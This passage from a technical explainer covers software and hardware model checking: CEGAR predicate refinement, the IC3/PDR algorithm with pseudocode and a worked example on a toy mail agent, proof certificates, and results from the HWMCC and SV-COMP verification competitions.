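Jhala and McMillan address this by limiting which formulas an interpolant may use. One version bans all numbers larger than k and starts with k=0. The solver then cannot write i−1 and has to find something more general, such as "if i=j then x=y". If no interpolant exists within the limit, the tool raises k. Jhala and McMillan proved that this procedure finishes whenever some finite set of predicates can prove the program safe.

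It may still run forever on a safe program for which no such set exists. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable finite set exists, so a tool cannot always check for one in advance.

### Too many predicates

Even when refinement finds the right predicates, they may produce too many abstract states to search. Each new predicate can double the number of states, so 30 predicates allow about a billion. Many combinations are contradictory or unreachable, as 12 of the mail agent's 16 were, but in the worst case the number of states to search still grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

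Computing the successors of an abstract state can also take many proofs. For every action and every predicate, Graf and Saidi use a theorem prover to check whether the predicate must be true after the action and whether it must be false. With four actions and four predicates, this can take 33 proofs per abstract state, including one to check whether any action is possible. For a small communication protocol, they built a five-state abstraction using 34 proofs in 68 seconds, but it was too coarse to prove the protocol correct without further work. They estimated that their method could reasonably compute successors a few thousand times.

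BLAST saves time by computing each predicate separately after a step. This takes time proportional to the number of predicates, while the most precise calculation can take exponential time. However, the faster method loses connections between predicates. If a step makes p and q either both true or both false, BLAST marks both values as unknown and doesn't record that they are equal. This can cause new false alarms, but the method still proved all the properties in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments.

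Using the fewest predicates is not always fastest either. Vinzent and colleagues describe earlier experiments on neural policies in which the running time was lowest with a moderate number. With too few predicates, each abstract state covered so many inputs that questions about the network took a long time to answer, and with too many, the number of abstract states grew exponentially.

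## How does IC3/PDR build a proof without exploring every path?

CEGAR picks predicates and then searches the abstract states they produce, and that search can become too large. IC3/PDR builds its proof without a separate search. It repeatedly finds a state that could lead to a forbidden outcome, then finds a short fact that excludes this state and many others like it, until the facts together form an inductive invariant. Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) compares this to how people prove systems correct, by building up small lemmas that rely on earlier ones. *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, by Een, Mishchenko and Brayton, simplified Bradley's IC3 algorithm, made it faster and named it PDR.

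### Frames

The algorithm keeps a sequence of formulas R₀, R₁, …, Rₖ, called frames. Each frame Rᵢ admits every state that the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually some others. The frames always satisfy four conditions:

1. R₀ is Init, the set of initial states.
2. Every state in Rᵢ is also in Rᵢ₊₁.
3. Every step from a state in Rᵢ leads to a state in Rᵢ₊₁.
4. No frame contains a forbidden state, except possibly the last.

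Apart from R₀, each frame is a list of lemmas that must all hold. A lemma is a clause that rules out one combination of values, such as "not (t=1 and f=0)". Every lemma in Rᵢ₊₁ is also in Rᵢ, so later frames have fewer lemmas and admit more states.

The proof is complete when two neighbouring frames, Rᵢ and Rᵢ₊₁, are equal. By the third condition, every step from Rᵢ then ends in Rᵢ. Rᵢ also contains the initial states and no forbidden ones, so it is an inductive invariant that proves safety.

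### The algorithm

In the pseudocode below, s and g are sets of states, each described by fixing the values of some variables. A prime mark refers to the state after the step.

```
prove():
    if Init ∧ Bad has a solution: return UNSAFE
    R[0] = Init;  R[1] = no lemmas;  k = 1
    repeat:
        while R[k] ∧ Bad has a solution m:
            if not block(shrink(m), k): return UNSAFE
        k = k + 1;  R[k] = no lemmas
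        for i = 1 to k − 1:                          (propagation)
            for each lemma c in R[i]:
                if R[i] ∧ Step ∧ ¬c′ has no solution:
                    add c to R[i+1]
            if R[i] = R[i+1]: return SAFE, with invariant R[i]

block(s, i):
    if s contains an initial state: return false
    while R[i−1] ∧ ¬s ∧ Step ∧ s′ has a solution m:
        if not block(shrink(m), i − 1): return false
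    g = generalise(s, i)
    add ¬g to R[1], …, R[i]
    return true

generalise(s, i):
    for each condition p in s:
        g = s without p
        if g contains no initial state
           and R[i−1] ∧ ¬g ∧ Step ∧ g′ has no solution:
            s = g
    return s
```

Each call to "block" handles a proof obligation, which consists of a set s of states that can all reach a forbidden state and a frame Rᵢ that must exclude them. The central query is

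Rᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ Step ∧ s′

A solution to the query is a state m in the previous frame, outside s, that can reach s in one step. Since m can also reach a forbidden state, it becomes a new obligation one frame earlier. If the obligations lead back to an initial state, they form a real counterexample. If the query has no solution, the tool can exclude s from every frame up to Rᵢ.

The solver returns a complete state, including values irrelevant to the problem, which the "shrink" routine removes. Een and colleagues set one variable at a time to "unknown" and simulate the step. If the step still certainly ends in s, the variable didn't matter. On 274 hard industrial problems, their program solved 38 with this routine and 11 without it.

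The term ¬s makes the query a test of relative induction, which checks whether a system outside s stays outside s, given what Rᵢ₋₁ already rules out. Ordinary induction over the first i steps justifies assuming ¬s. No run starts in s, and because earlier frames are subsets of later ones, the same query also rules out entering s at any earlier step.

Without this term, the solver could report a set of states as its own predecessor. For example, browsing from a state with t=1, a=0 and f=0 leads to another state with the same three values but a different n.

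### The mail agent

The run on the mail agent produces three lemmas:

- A: l=0
- B: not (t=1 and f=0)
- C: not (t=1 and a=0 and f=0)

With k=1, R₁ has no lemmas yet and therefore includes states with l=1. The agent can't reach l=1 from its start in one action, so the tool adds A to R₁.

With k=2, the tool first tries to propagate A to R₂. This fails because R₁ still contains a state with t=1, a=0 and f=0, from which a send leaks the secret. When the tool then tries to exclude l=1 from R₂, the solver returns such a state as the predecessor. Shrinking this state's description removes n and l, which leaves an obligation to exclude "t=1, a=0, f=0" from R₁.

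No single action from the start leads there, so the tool looks for a shorter lemma:

- Dropping t=1 would include the initial state.
- Dropping f=0 leaves "t=1, a=0", which the agent reaches with one read.
- Dropping a=0 leaves "t=1, f=0", which no single action reaches, because reading closes the gate.

The tool therefore learns B. This removes the predecessor, and A can join R₂.

B is too general. It holds for runs of at most one action, but an approval after a read leads to the harmless state t=1, a=1, f=0, which violates B. B therefore fails to propagate to R₂ when k=3. The solver again finds the state t=1, a=0, f=0, and the tool must now exclude it from R₂. It can no longer drop the condition a=0, because R₁ admits the state after a read, and an approval there leads to a state with t=1 and f=0. The tool keeps all three conditions and learns C.

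With k=4, C propagates from R₂ to R₃ because reading sets f=1, approval sets a=1, and the other two actions don't change t, a or f. R₂ and R₃ are now identical, so the tool reports that the agent is safe.

| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After blocking, k=1 | A | | |
| After blocking, k=2 | A, B | A | |
| After blocking, k=3 | A, B, C | A, C | A |
| After propagation, k=4 | A, B, C | A, C | A, C |

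A and C together are the handmade invariant F in different words. The lemma B stays behind in R₁, where it does no harm.

An improvement by Een and colleagues would finish this proof one round earlier. After excluding a set of states from one frame, their program immediately tries to exclude the same set from the next, so it would have found C while k was still 2. This also lets the algorithm find counterexamples longer than the sequence of frames. On one Intel benchmark, Bradley's program found a 124-step counterexample with k no higher than 49.

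### One copy of the step relation

Bounded model checking needs a copy of Step for every step because its formula describes a whole run. IC3/PDR checks one step at a time. The frame Rᵢ₋₁ summarises what could have happened before that step, and the obligation s summarises what could go wrong after it.

To prove the mail agent safe by searching up to its completeness threshold of 1,001 steps, bounded model checking would need a single formula with 1,001 copies of Step and 14,028 state variables (14 for each of 1,002 states). Every IC3/PDR query has one copy of Step and 28 state variables.

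In exchange, IC3/PDR makes many queries. In one of Bradley's runs, the program made 753,335 queries in 178 seconds, reached k=119 and produced a proof of 1,723 clauses.

Een and colleagues argue that small queries also lead to better lemmas. A solver given a formula for a whole run can combine facts from any step of the run, and the result may not generalise. IC3/PDR uses the facts it already has about the previous frame and goes further back only when a query shows they are too weak.

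This advantage applies mostly to proofs. If the gate stays open after a read at n=999, the shortest leak still takes 1,001 actions, and IC3/PDR has to trace its chain of obligations back through all of them. Een and colleagues found that bounded model checking was better on average at finding counterexamples, although IC3/PDR found some that it missed.

On a finite system the algorithm always finishes. Each new lemma excludes at least one more state from some frame, so blocking must end for any fixed k. Until two neighbouring frames are identical, each frame admits at least one more state than the frame before it, which limits the mail agent to at most 16,000 frames. The run above needed four. Een and colleagues note that the theoretical bound does not explain why the algorithm works well in practice.

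### Better generalisation

If the tool excluded states one by one, it would exclude each of the thousand values of n separately. Its speed therefore depends largely on how well it generalises. Een and colleagues found that blocking took about 80% of the running time, most of it in generalisation. Bradley tested a variant that produced lower-quality lemmas more quickly, and it solved 31 fewer competition problems.

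Relative induction also helps here. TU Graz's *Property-Directed Reachability or IC3* gives an example in which a tool must exclude every four-bit state that starts with 11. A step from 1110 to 1111 would otherwise prevent this, but the term ¬g limits the check to steps that start outside the set, and this one starts inside it.

It also makes the best lemma harder to find. Dropping a condition enlarges g, which makes ¬g a stronger assumption, so a query that fails now may succeed once the tool also drops another condition. Finding the shortest lemma can take exponential time. Bradley's program stops after three failed attempts to drop a condition.

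Researchers disagree about how much the order of these attempts matters. Bradley got poor results from a fixed, arbitrary order. Een and colleagues reversed the order he recommended and saw no difference. *AutoPDR* (2026) treats the order as one of many settings to choose for each circuit. One of these settings gives different priorities to control logic and the parts that carry data.

Newer tools take extra steps when dropping a condition fails. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CTG, which tries to exclude the state that caused the failure. If it succeeds, the shorter lemma may then pass the check. An extended version, EXCTG, also tries to exclude that state's predecessors, and their predecessors in turn. For the mail agent's lemma C, the state that caused the failure was the one after a read. The agent can reach that state, so CTG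 would have correctly kept a=0.

This extra work doesn't always help. The rIC3 tool starts with plain dropping and uses CTG and EXCTG only for states that it has repeatedly failed to block. In a test on 840 problems, this solved 606, compared with 590 when the tool always used CTG. *A-IC3* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) replaces such fixed rules with a multi-armed bandit, a simple learning method that tries several strategies and increasingly favours the ones that work. *LeGend* (2026) uses machine learning to generate the lemmas. A bad choice of strategy can waste time, but it can't make a proof wrong as long as a solver checks every lemma before the tool adds it.

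### Running it in parallel

IC3's running time varies a lot on the same problem, because happening to find a useful lemma early can save hours. A simple way to exploit this is to start several copies with different random seeds and stop when one finishes. Bradley also let the copies exchange lemmas, which made them faster than independent copies on most of the problems he tried.

Vlačić (2026) found in *Beyond Lemma Sharing* that sharing lemmas alone gave a speedup of only 1.16 over 16 independent copies of rIC3. When a lemma fails to propagate, ordinary sharing sends no message, so every copy runs the same query and gets the same result. These failed attempts are slow because they are queries with a solution, which Een and colleagues measured to be about twice as common as queries without one and to take five times as long.

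Vlačić also had each copy report its failed propagations, which raised the speedup to 2.23. A reported failure can mislead another copy whose extra lemmas would have let the propagation succeed. Skipping that propagation cannot make the proof wrong, but it can delay it, so a central process first makes sure that the copies have each other's lemmas.

With 64 processes, the speedup over the same 16 independent copies was 2.55, less than one might hope. Vlačić also tried distributing the proof obligations from a shared queue, but the speedup fell from 1.83 with 16 processes to 1.56 with 64. He has no convincing explanation for why this method is slower than lemma sharing.

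### Beyond finite systems

An SMT solver can answer the same queries about integers, but there may be infinitely many states to exclude. Take Bradley's three-line program, which repeatedly adds 1 to x and the old x to y. To show that y ≥ 1 always holds, a tool could work backwards and compute exactly what must be true one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. It would get

x + y ≥ 1, 2x + y ≥ 0, 3x + y ≥ −2, …

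and never finish, although the single lemma x ≥ 0 completes the proof. Extensions of IC3/PDR differ mainly in how they try to find lemmas like this one.

The IC3ia algorithm uses **implicit predicate abstraction**, building all lemmas and obligations from a fixed set of predicates. When the solver returns a state, IC3ia records only which predicates are true in that state and which are false. The queries still use the real Step, so IC3ia never has to compute the abstraction that CEGAR would search. These predicates have finitely many combinations of truth values, so the algorithm finishes.

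IC3ia may still find a spurious counterexample, because one real step can end in one state while the next starts from a different state with the same predicate values. The tool then checks the whole path and takes new predicates from interpolants, as CEGAR does. The lemmas it has already found remain valid. But checking the path takes one copy of Step per step, so IC3ia loses part of its advantage over bounded model checking. It can also keep adding predicates forever.

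**Constrained Horn clauses.** These are rules with unknown formulas in them. For a simple transition system there is one unknown, Inv, and three rules:

- Init(x) implies Inv(x)
- Inv(x) ∧ Step(x, x′) implies Inv(x′)
- Inv(x) ∧ Bad(x) implies false

Solving them means finding an inductive invariant that proves safety. A program with procedures has an additional unknown for each procedure, a summary that relates its inputs to its outputs. The tool can then reuse that summary wherever the program calls the procedure, including in recursive calls.

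Spacer, an engine in the Z3 solver, applies the ideas of IC3/PDR to such rules. When the solver returns a single state, Spacer computes a condition that covers this state and others that can take the same step. For linear arithmetic, each backward step produces only finitely many such conditions, so Spacer does not get stuck handling states one at a time. It can still add frames forever, because it may produce the endless series above instead of finding x ≥ 0.

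Tools for finite hardware can avoid these problems by turning every number into bits. But Su and colleagues report that this makes rIC3 relatively inefficient on arithmetic and unable to handle arrays, because writing out every cell of a large memory produces an enormous circuit. AVR, which doesn't split numbers into bits, solved 22 problems that no other engine in their comparison could.

### The invariant as a certificate

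When IC3/PDR reports that a system is safe, the final frame is a certificate that anyone can check. A separate program substitutes it for Inv in the three Horn clauses above and checks each clause with one solver query. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the invariant. A bug in generalisation or a badly trained heuristic could still make the tool miss a proof, but an invalid invariant would fail one of the checks. The checker's solver still has to be correct, though SAT solvers can produce proofs of their answers that another program can check.

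The hardware model checking competition made certificates compulsory in 2024. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A certificate for a safe circuit is a second circuit with its own property. Two solver checks show that this property is inductive. Three more show that the second circuit covers every run of the original and that its property implies the original one. The two circuits can differ, so a tool may simplify a design before proving it safe.

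The requirement exposed many errors. In tests before the competition, every participating tool produced invalid certificates. After the developers fixed what they could, 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition were still invalid. Eight of these were supposed counterexamples for circuits that other tools had proved safe.

Checking took fairly little time, adding 34% to the total for rIC3, the winner. Over 80% of the certificates for safe circuits were less than twice as large as the circuit. Some were far larger, including one with more than 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000. Froleyks and colleagues say that certificates for tools that reason about whole numbers instead of bits still need work, partly because they depend on SMT solvers.

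A tool can also aim for invariants that are easy to check. In *Certificate-Aware Property-Directed Reachability*, Ferdowsi and Kovacs (2026) trained a ranking program that decides which candidate lemmas PDR tries first. A solver still checks every lemma, so the ranking program cannot introduce an error. With ranking, the tool solved six more problems from the 2024 competition than without it, and the median time to check its invariants fell by 49%. Some of this gain came from removing redundant parts that a clean-up program could have removed afterwards. When Ferdowsi and Kovacs ran the same clean-up program on both sets of invariants, checking was still 38.5% faster with ranking.

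### When it fails

IC3/PDR can succeed quickly only if its lemmas can express a short invariant. In the original algorithm, lemmas are clauses over the system's state variables. A condition on whether an odd or even number of 32 bits are on, for example, takes 2³¹ clauses, or about 2 billion. Een and colleagues call the restriction to clauses a possible drawback, but also credit it for the algorithm's efficient generalisation, since dropping conditions from a clause is simple.

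Lemmas can be simpler if they are allowed to mention the circuit's internal wires. For example, a circuit that computes whether the number of 1 bits is even already has a wire carrying the answer, so a lemma that mentions this wire needs only one condition. Su and colleagues included this option in rIC3. It solved some problems that their other configurations could not, but the total number solved fell from 606 to 564 because every extra variable gives the tool more to consider. Luka and Vizel's PDRER method goes further by defining new variables for facts that the circuit doesn't compute.

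Each query must also be fast. Su and colleagues report that a typical hardware query takes milliseconds, and Bradley's run with 753,335 queries averaged about a quarter of a millisecond each. If every query took one second, the same run would last almost nine days. Queries can become that slow when a single step of the system involves a lot of computation, such as multiplying large numbers or running a neural network to choose the next action. The network then becomes part of Step, and the solver has to reason about it in every query that involves the agent's choice.

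## How far have these methods scaled in hardware and software?

Most of the public evidence on how well these methods scale comes from two competitions, one for hardware and one for software, in which research groups run their tools on the same problems under the same limits. Worst-case theory can't predict how often real designs have short proofs, or how often a tool finds them in reasonable time.

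The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC), which started in 2007, and the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which followed in 2012, both grew out of an argument at a 2006 workshop. Froleyks and colleagues recount that Daniel Kröning and Armin Biere wanted to compare tools on gate-level circuit descriptions because these have a simple and clear meaning, while Dirk Beyer preferred C programs, whose meaning is much harder to define.

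### The hardware record

Bradley's IC3 program came third in its first HWMCC, in 2010. ABC, a Berkeley tool that soon added its own version of PDR, dominated the competition's bit-level track from 2008 onwards. Bit-level problems describe a circuit in single bits, while word-level problems keep numbers whole and sometimes include arrays, which model memories. In 2020 the organisers concentrated on word-level problems, and the word-level tool AVR was the overall winner (HWMCC, 2020). The competition then paused until 2024, when rIC3 entered for the first time and won both the bit-level track and the word-level track without arrays. It won both again in 2025.

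Some of this progress comes from better software rather than faster computers. Froleyks and colleagues ran rIC3 and the 2020 version of ABC on the problems and machines used in 2020. rIC3 solved 36 more problems than ABC and was faster on 247 of the 256 that both solved. Su and colleagues compared single-threaded programs on 840 problems. IC3ref, Bradley's own reference version of the algorithm, solved 486, ABC's version of PDR solved 516, and rIC3 solved 606.

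*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the competition's organisers started with 20,532 word-level problems and removed 5,412 that every participating tool had solved within 10 seconds. They sorted the rest into 12 families by submitter and year, then drew problems at random, capping the number from each family. This left 330 problems without arrays and 310 with them. The organisers also translated the 330 array-free problems into single bits for the bit-level track. Each tool had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine with 120 GB of memory.

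These are the bit-level safety results of the competing tools:

| Tool | Answers out of 330 | With a valid certificate | Of these, proofs of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| rIC3 | 274 | 274 | 175 |
| rIC3-multi | 271 | 266 | 165 |
| SuperCAR | 255 | 255 | 158 |
| aIC3 | 250 | 248 | 167 |
| Avy | 245 | 226 | 158 |
| NCIP | 135 | 135 | 77 |

The other 99 answers from rIC3 were counterexamples. In the word-level track without arrays, rIC3 turned every number into bits and solved 267 of 330 problems, against 233 for AVR. Problems with arrays were much harder, and the best tool, Pono, solved 165 of 310. Across all tools, 86 of the 594 bit-level problems (330 safety and 264 liveness) and 171 of the 640 word-level problems remained unsolved.

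More time would probably have made little difference. Su and colleagues tested rIC3 on the 319 problems from 2024, with the same one-hour limit. It solved 245 in an average of about three minutes each, judging by their figures. It ran out of time on 73 others and out of memory on one. When it finds a good set of lemmas, it usually does so early.

The competition version of rIC3 runs 16 threads in parallel. Eleven run IC3 with different settings, four run bounded model checking, and one runs k-induction, a stronger form of induction that assumes the property has held for the previous k steps. Other leading tools use similar mixtures because settings that solve one group of hard problems often slow the tool down on the rest.

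Some tools lost part of their score because of the certificate requirement. Preiner and colleagues report that the checkers rejected 23 of 833 bit-level counterexamples and 9 of 992 bit-level proofs. Avy lost 18 answers this way and another because its check ran out of time. ABC's competition version, which the organisers entered for comparison, reported 167 proofs but cannot produce certificates for them. Word-level tools had to provide certificates only for counterexamples, and 7 of the 1,180 were wrong. Nobody checked these tools' proofs independently, but the organisers plan to require certificates for them too.

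Chip designers also don't always ask for a full proof. From 2012 to 2017, HWMCC had a track that rewarded tools for ruling out counterexamples to unsolved problems up to as many steps as possible. Froleyks and colleagues explain that this reflected the common industrial practice of relying on bounded model checking to a great depth.

### Secrets inside a chip

Non-interference, a property from hardware security, resembles the mail agent's rule but is stricter. It requires that changing a secret never changes anything an outsider can observe. This covers indirect leaks, such as a calculation that takes longer for some secret values than for others.

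A violation of non-interference consists of two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different outputs, so a single run cannot violate it. The standard solution is to combine two copies of the design into one system, where both copies receive the same public inputs but each has its own secret. Non-interference then becomes an ordinary safety property of the combined system, whose forbidden states are those where the copies' outputs differ.

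Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, adapted IC3 to such doubled systems, where the standard algorithm wastes effort in two ways. It learns a lemma about one copy and later has to discover the same lemma about the other. It also finds it expensive to prove that two registers are equal. For a pair of 64-bit registers r₁ and r₂, it needs two lemmas for each bit:

- not (bit i of r₁ is 1 and bit i of r₂ is 0)
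- not (bit i of r₁ is 0 and bit i of r₂ is 1)

That makes 128 lemmas for one fact.

To reduce the repetition, SecIC3 swaps the two copies in every lemma it learns and adds the result as another lemma. This is sound because the copies are identical, so any reachable state remains reachable when they are swapped. To handle equality, SecIC3 adds a bit for each pair of registers that is 1 when they differ. A single lemma stating that this bit is 0 can then replace all 128. After the usual generalisation step, the tool looks for conditions that require a register bit to be 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, and tries to replace them with the added bit. A solver checks each replacement before the tool accepts it.

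Tan and colleagues tested SecIC3 on ten open-source designs, trying to prove that secret data doesn't affect timing, such as when an arithmetic unit signals that its result is ready. The table gives sizes for the doubled systems and compares the faster of two standard tools, ABC and rIC3, with the fastest version of SecIC3. The time limit was one hour.

| Design | Registers (bits) | Gates | Standard IC3 | SecIC3 |
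|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor, 8-bit | 38 | 836 | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Modular exponentiation | 132 | 1,300 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Floating-point adder | 488 | 8,695 | 249 s | 44.8 s |
| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 18,128 | no proof | no proof |
| Integer multiplier | 530 | 7,926 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Cache | 718 | 5,630 | 1,419 s | 44 s |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 9,531 | no proof | no proof |
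| Secure enclave | 2,866 | 1,199,964 | 92.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Sodor processor | 4,004 | 51,063 | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Rocket processor | 9,026 | 123,774 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |

The speedups on the eight proved designs range from 2x to 49.3x and average 16.5x. For the floating-point divider, SecIC3 at least showed that nothing leaks in the first 103 clock cycles, compared with 62 for the standard tools. For the multiplier, it showed this for 15 cycles, compared with 14.

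The speedups are somewhat inflated, because they compare the best of 14 versions of SecIC3 with the best of two standard tools, and someone with a new design would not know in advance which version to run. Tan and colleagues recommend combining the swapped lemmas with some form of replacement. One such combination, built on rIC3, was slower than plain rIC3 on four of the eight designs, although it cut the time for the cache from 2,970 seconds to 87.

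All eight proofs also depend on assumptions, because none of the designs has constant timing when its inputs are unrestricted. Only some of the Sodor processor's instructions are supposed to take constant time, so Tan and colleagues limited the program in memory to certain arithmetic instructions and excluded branches. They note that earlier work on proving such properties was limited to small systems and did not scale to real-world designs.

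An alternative method marks every signal that might depend on a secret and checks whether a mark ever reaches an output. It can raise false alarms, because a signal may be computed from a secret without revealing anything about it. Doubling the design avoids these false alarms but gives the model checker a larger system to check.

### Device drivers

In software, the first large success came from Microsoft. Device drivers are programs that connect an operating system to hardware such as printers and disks, and an error in one can crash the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributed 85% of Windows XP crashes to driver bugs. Many of these bugs came from the complicated rules for how a driver may call the rest of Windows, such as the rule that a driver must not take a lock it already holds.

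Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani started SLAM, a CEGAR tool that checks whether a C program obeys given rules. It uses predicate abstraction to turn the program into one with only true-or-false variables. Microsoft then built Static Driver Verifier around SLAM to check Windows device drivers. The verifier came with more than 60 rules and a model of the operating system that calls the driver in every way Windows might, so driver developers did not have to write any properties or assumptions. Ball and colleagues tried it on more than 100 drivers.

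False alarms were the main obstacle to wider use. They arose when the tool ran out of time or memory before it could rule out a path, or when some of its shortcuts lost information it needed. Without these limits, CEGAR should produce none, because it checks every counterexample against the real program. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports that an improved version reduced the false alarm rate from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of drivers. The rate was under 0.05% for a newer class written against a simpler interface. Microsoft then made the check compulsory for its Windows 7 drivers.

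BLAST, the research tool that introduced lazy abstraction, was also tested on drivers. Dirk Beyer, one of its developers, later led the work on CPAchecker, a framework that can run predicate abstraction, tracking of exact values, bounded model checking and other methods separately or together. Researchers can therefore compare these methods without differences in the surrounding code affecting the results.

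### The software competition in 2026

SV-COMP 2026 had 36,402 tasks in C. Each consists of a program, one of six properties and the known correct answer. The properties include reachability (a certain function is never called), memory safety and termination. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the rules and results. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. For each category, the table shows the medal winner that solved the most tasks.

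| Category | Tasks | Tool | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 56% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 92% |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 | 80% |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 | 82% |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 | 83% |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 | 44% |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | CPAchecker | 21,632 | 59% |

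CPAchecker solved the most tasks overall but ranked second to UAutomizer, which solved 16,550. A correct proof earns two points and a correct counterexample earns one, while a false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong proof loses 32. The overall score also weights each category equally, however many tasks it contains, which helped UAutomizer because it was better at termination and overflow.

The share for software systems is the most relevant to ordinary code. This category contains Linux drivers, standard command-line utilities, a library from Amazon, and 836 tasks from an Intel module that isolates virtual machines from one another. Every medal winner left more than half of these tasks unsolved. The winner, Mopsa, uses abstract interpretation rather than CEGAR or IC3/PDR. Abstract interpretation tracks sets of possible values through the program, using kinds of abstraction chosen in advance.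 It is fast and works well for proofs, but it may report a possible violation only because the abstraction is too crude.

The overall medallists work in different ways. UAutomizer, which won the contest for proofs, is a CEGAR tool that works out why one path is impossible and removes all paths that are impossible for the same reason. Symbiotic, which won the contest for finding bugs, first deletes parts of the program that cannot affect the property and then uses symbolic execution, which follows individual paths with formulas in place of concrete values. CPAchecker uses most of the 24 techniques that Beyer and Strejček compiled from the teams' own descriptions.

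Software verifiers can also use hardware model checkers. SoSy-Lab's *From Programs to Circuits* (2026) describes CPV, which translates C programs into word-level circuits and passes them to hardware model checkers such as AVR and Pono. CPV scored 10,626 points in reachability, fourth among the actively maintained tools and close to Symbiotic's 10,788. It was weaker on some features that circuits lack, such as recursion. On recursive programs, SV-COMP (2026) lists it with 58 of 278 possible points, against 130 for CPAchecker.

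The three overall medallists rarely gave wrong answers. Together they solved tasks 54,340 times and gave 19 wrong answers, six of them wrong proofs. Other tools did worse, including iekke, which won a medal for third place in concurrency but raised 44 false alarms and gave 22 wrong proofs.

Outside a competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so an independent check matters more. Tools in SV-COMP normally supply a "witness", which for a proof usually contains some invariants, and other programs try to confirm it. This is less reliable than checking a hardware certificate. SV-COMP accepts proofs without witnesses for memory safety and for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complicated memory use, because it has no supported format for correctness witnesses in those cases. In the reachability category, ESBMC-kind gave 2,456 correct answers that no validator could confirm.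 Validators also make mistakes, and UAutomizer, the winner among those checking proofs, confirmed 11 incorrect witnesses. Even the official verdict on most witnesses comes from a vote among the validators.

### Size and difficulty

The number of states is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Counting both copies of each design, the greatest common divisor unit in the SecIC3 tests has 38 register bits, or about 275 billion possible states, and the Rocket processor has 9,026 register bits, or 2^9,026 possible states. Plain rIC3 took 7.1 seconds on the divisor unit and 6.3 seconds on the processor.

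Gate counts don't predict verification time either. The secure enclave has about 1.2 million gates and took 92 seconds, while the cache has 5,630 gates and took 1,419 seconds. No version of any tool could solve the floating-point multiplier, which has 18,128 gates.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how much of the design it has to cover and how simply the lemmas can express it. Tan and colleagues don't analyse why the processors were so easy to verify. A likely reason is that, once the assumptions exclude instructions with variable timing, the proof mostly has to show that matching control registers in the two copies stay equal, so the contents of thousands of other registers don't matter. In the floating-point units, timing may depend on the numbers themselves, which would force the proof to include some arithmetic.

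Lines of code are also a poor measure of how hard a program is to verify. BLAST could check C programs of more than 130,000 lines, yet a loop of a few lines that subtracts 1 from two variables can make a CEGAR tool keep refining its abstraction forever. A long program can be easy to check when most of its code is irrelevant to the property, as with a driver that takes and releases its lock in only a few places.

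Difficulty also depends on the tool, so no measure of the program alone could predict the results of both CPAchecker and UAutomizer. On Juliet, a large collection of small artificial programs with typical memory errors, CPAchecker got all 4,709 possible points and UAutomizer got 3,151. On memory safety for programs with arrays, UAutomizer got 356 of 406 points and CPAchecker got 131.

### What made this possible

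Hardware verifiers start from a precise description of the system, because a circuit's gates and registers already form a transition system. By contrast, the C standard leaves the effect of some operations open, and a verifier for C also has to model memory, pointers and library functions. Beyer and Strejček call clear formal semantics "painfully missing" for C and Java. SV-COMP 2026 therefore tried out SV-LIB, a new format that gives programs an exact meaning.

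Static Driver Verifier checked rules that depend on little of a driver's state, such as rules about locks and the order of certain calls. It did not check whether a printer driver prints the right page. Checking one of these rules often requires tracking only a flag or two, and most of the driver's data is irrelevant. SecIC3's timing properties cover a whole processor, but their proofs can often be built from many simple equalities.

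**Human preparation.** Engineers split systems into parts and tell the tool what each part may assume about the rest. Microsoft checked one driver at a time against a model of Windows, rather than Windows as a whole. Specialists had to write the model, but thousands of developers could then use it. Tan and colleagues likewise checked individual components and restricted their inputs. Each assumption makes the proof easier, but somebody has to enforce or justify it. For example, the proof of constant timing for the Sodor processor does not cover programs that contain branches.

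Competitions let researchers compare their tools on shared test problems and find many cases on which the tools fail. During the training phase of SV-COMP 2026, the organisers carried out 7.5 million verification runs and sent the results to the teams so that they could fix errors. These runs used 53 years of processor time, compared with nine years for the final evaluation.

**Faster solvers.** Su and colleagues wrote a SAT solver for the small, quick queries that IC3 produces. For each query, it considers only the variables that can affect the result. When they replaced it with MiniSat, an older general-purpose solver, rIC3 solved 564 problems instead of 606. Those 42 problems are about a third of rIC3's lead over IC3ref, so most of the lead must come from other improvements, including better generalisation and simplifying the circuit beforehand. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) similarly points out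 that a practical model checker combines preprocessing, an algorithm and a solver, so a fair test of one has to hold the others fixed.

These conditions reinforce one another. A faster solver helps little without an exact description of what each step of the system does, and that description doesn't help if the property depends on all of it. No experiment has varied all five conditions separately, so the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each one contributed.

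### What the benchmarks leave out

A result such as 274 out of 330 does not estimate how many real designs a tool can verify. The organisers removed easy problems, which makes the competition look harder than everyday work. On the other hand, every problem already has a formal model and a written property, so the figures leave out cases where engineers could not write these or spent months doing so. They also leave out designs that companies keep secret.

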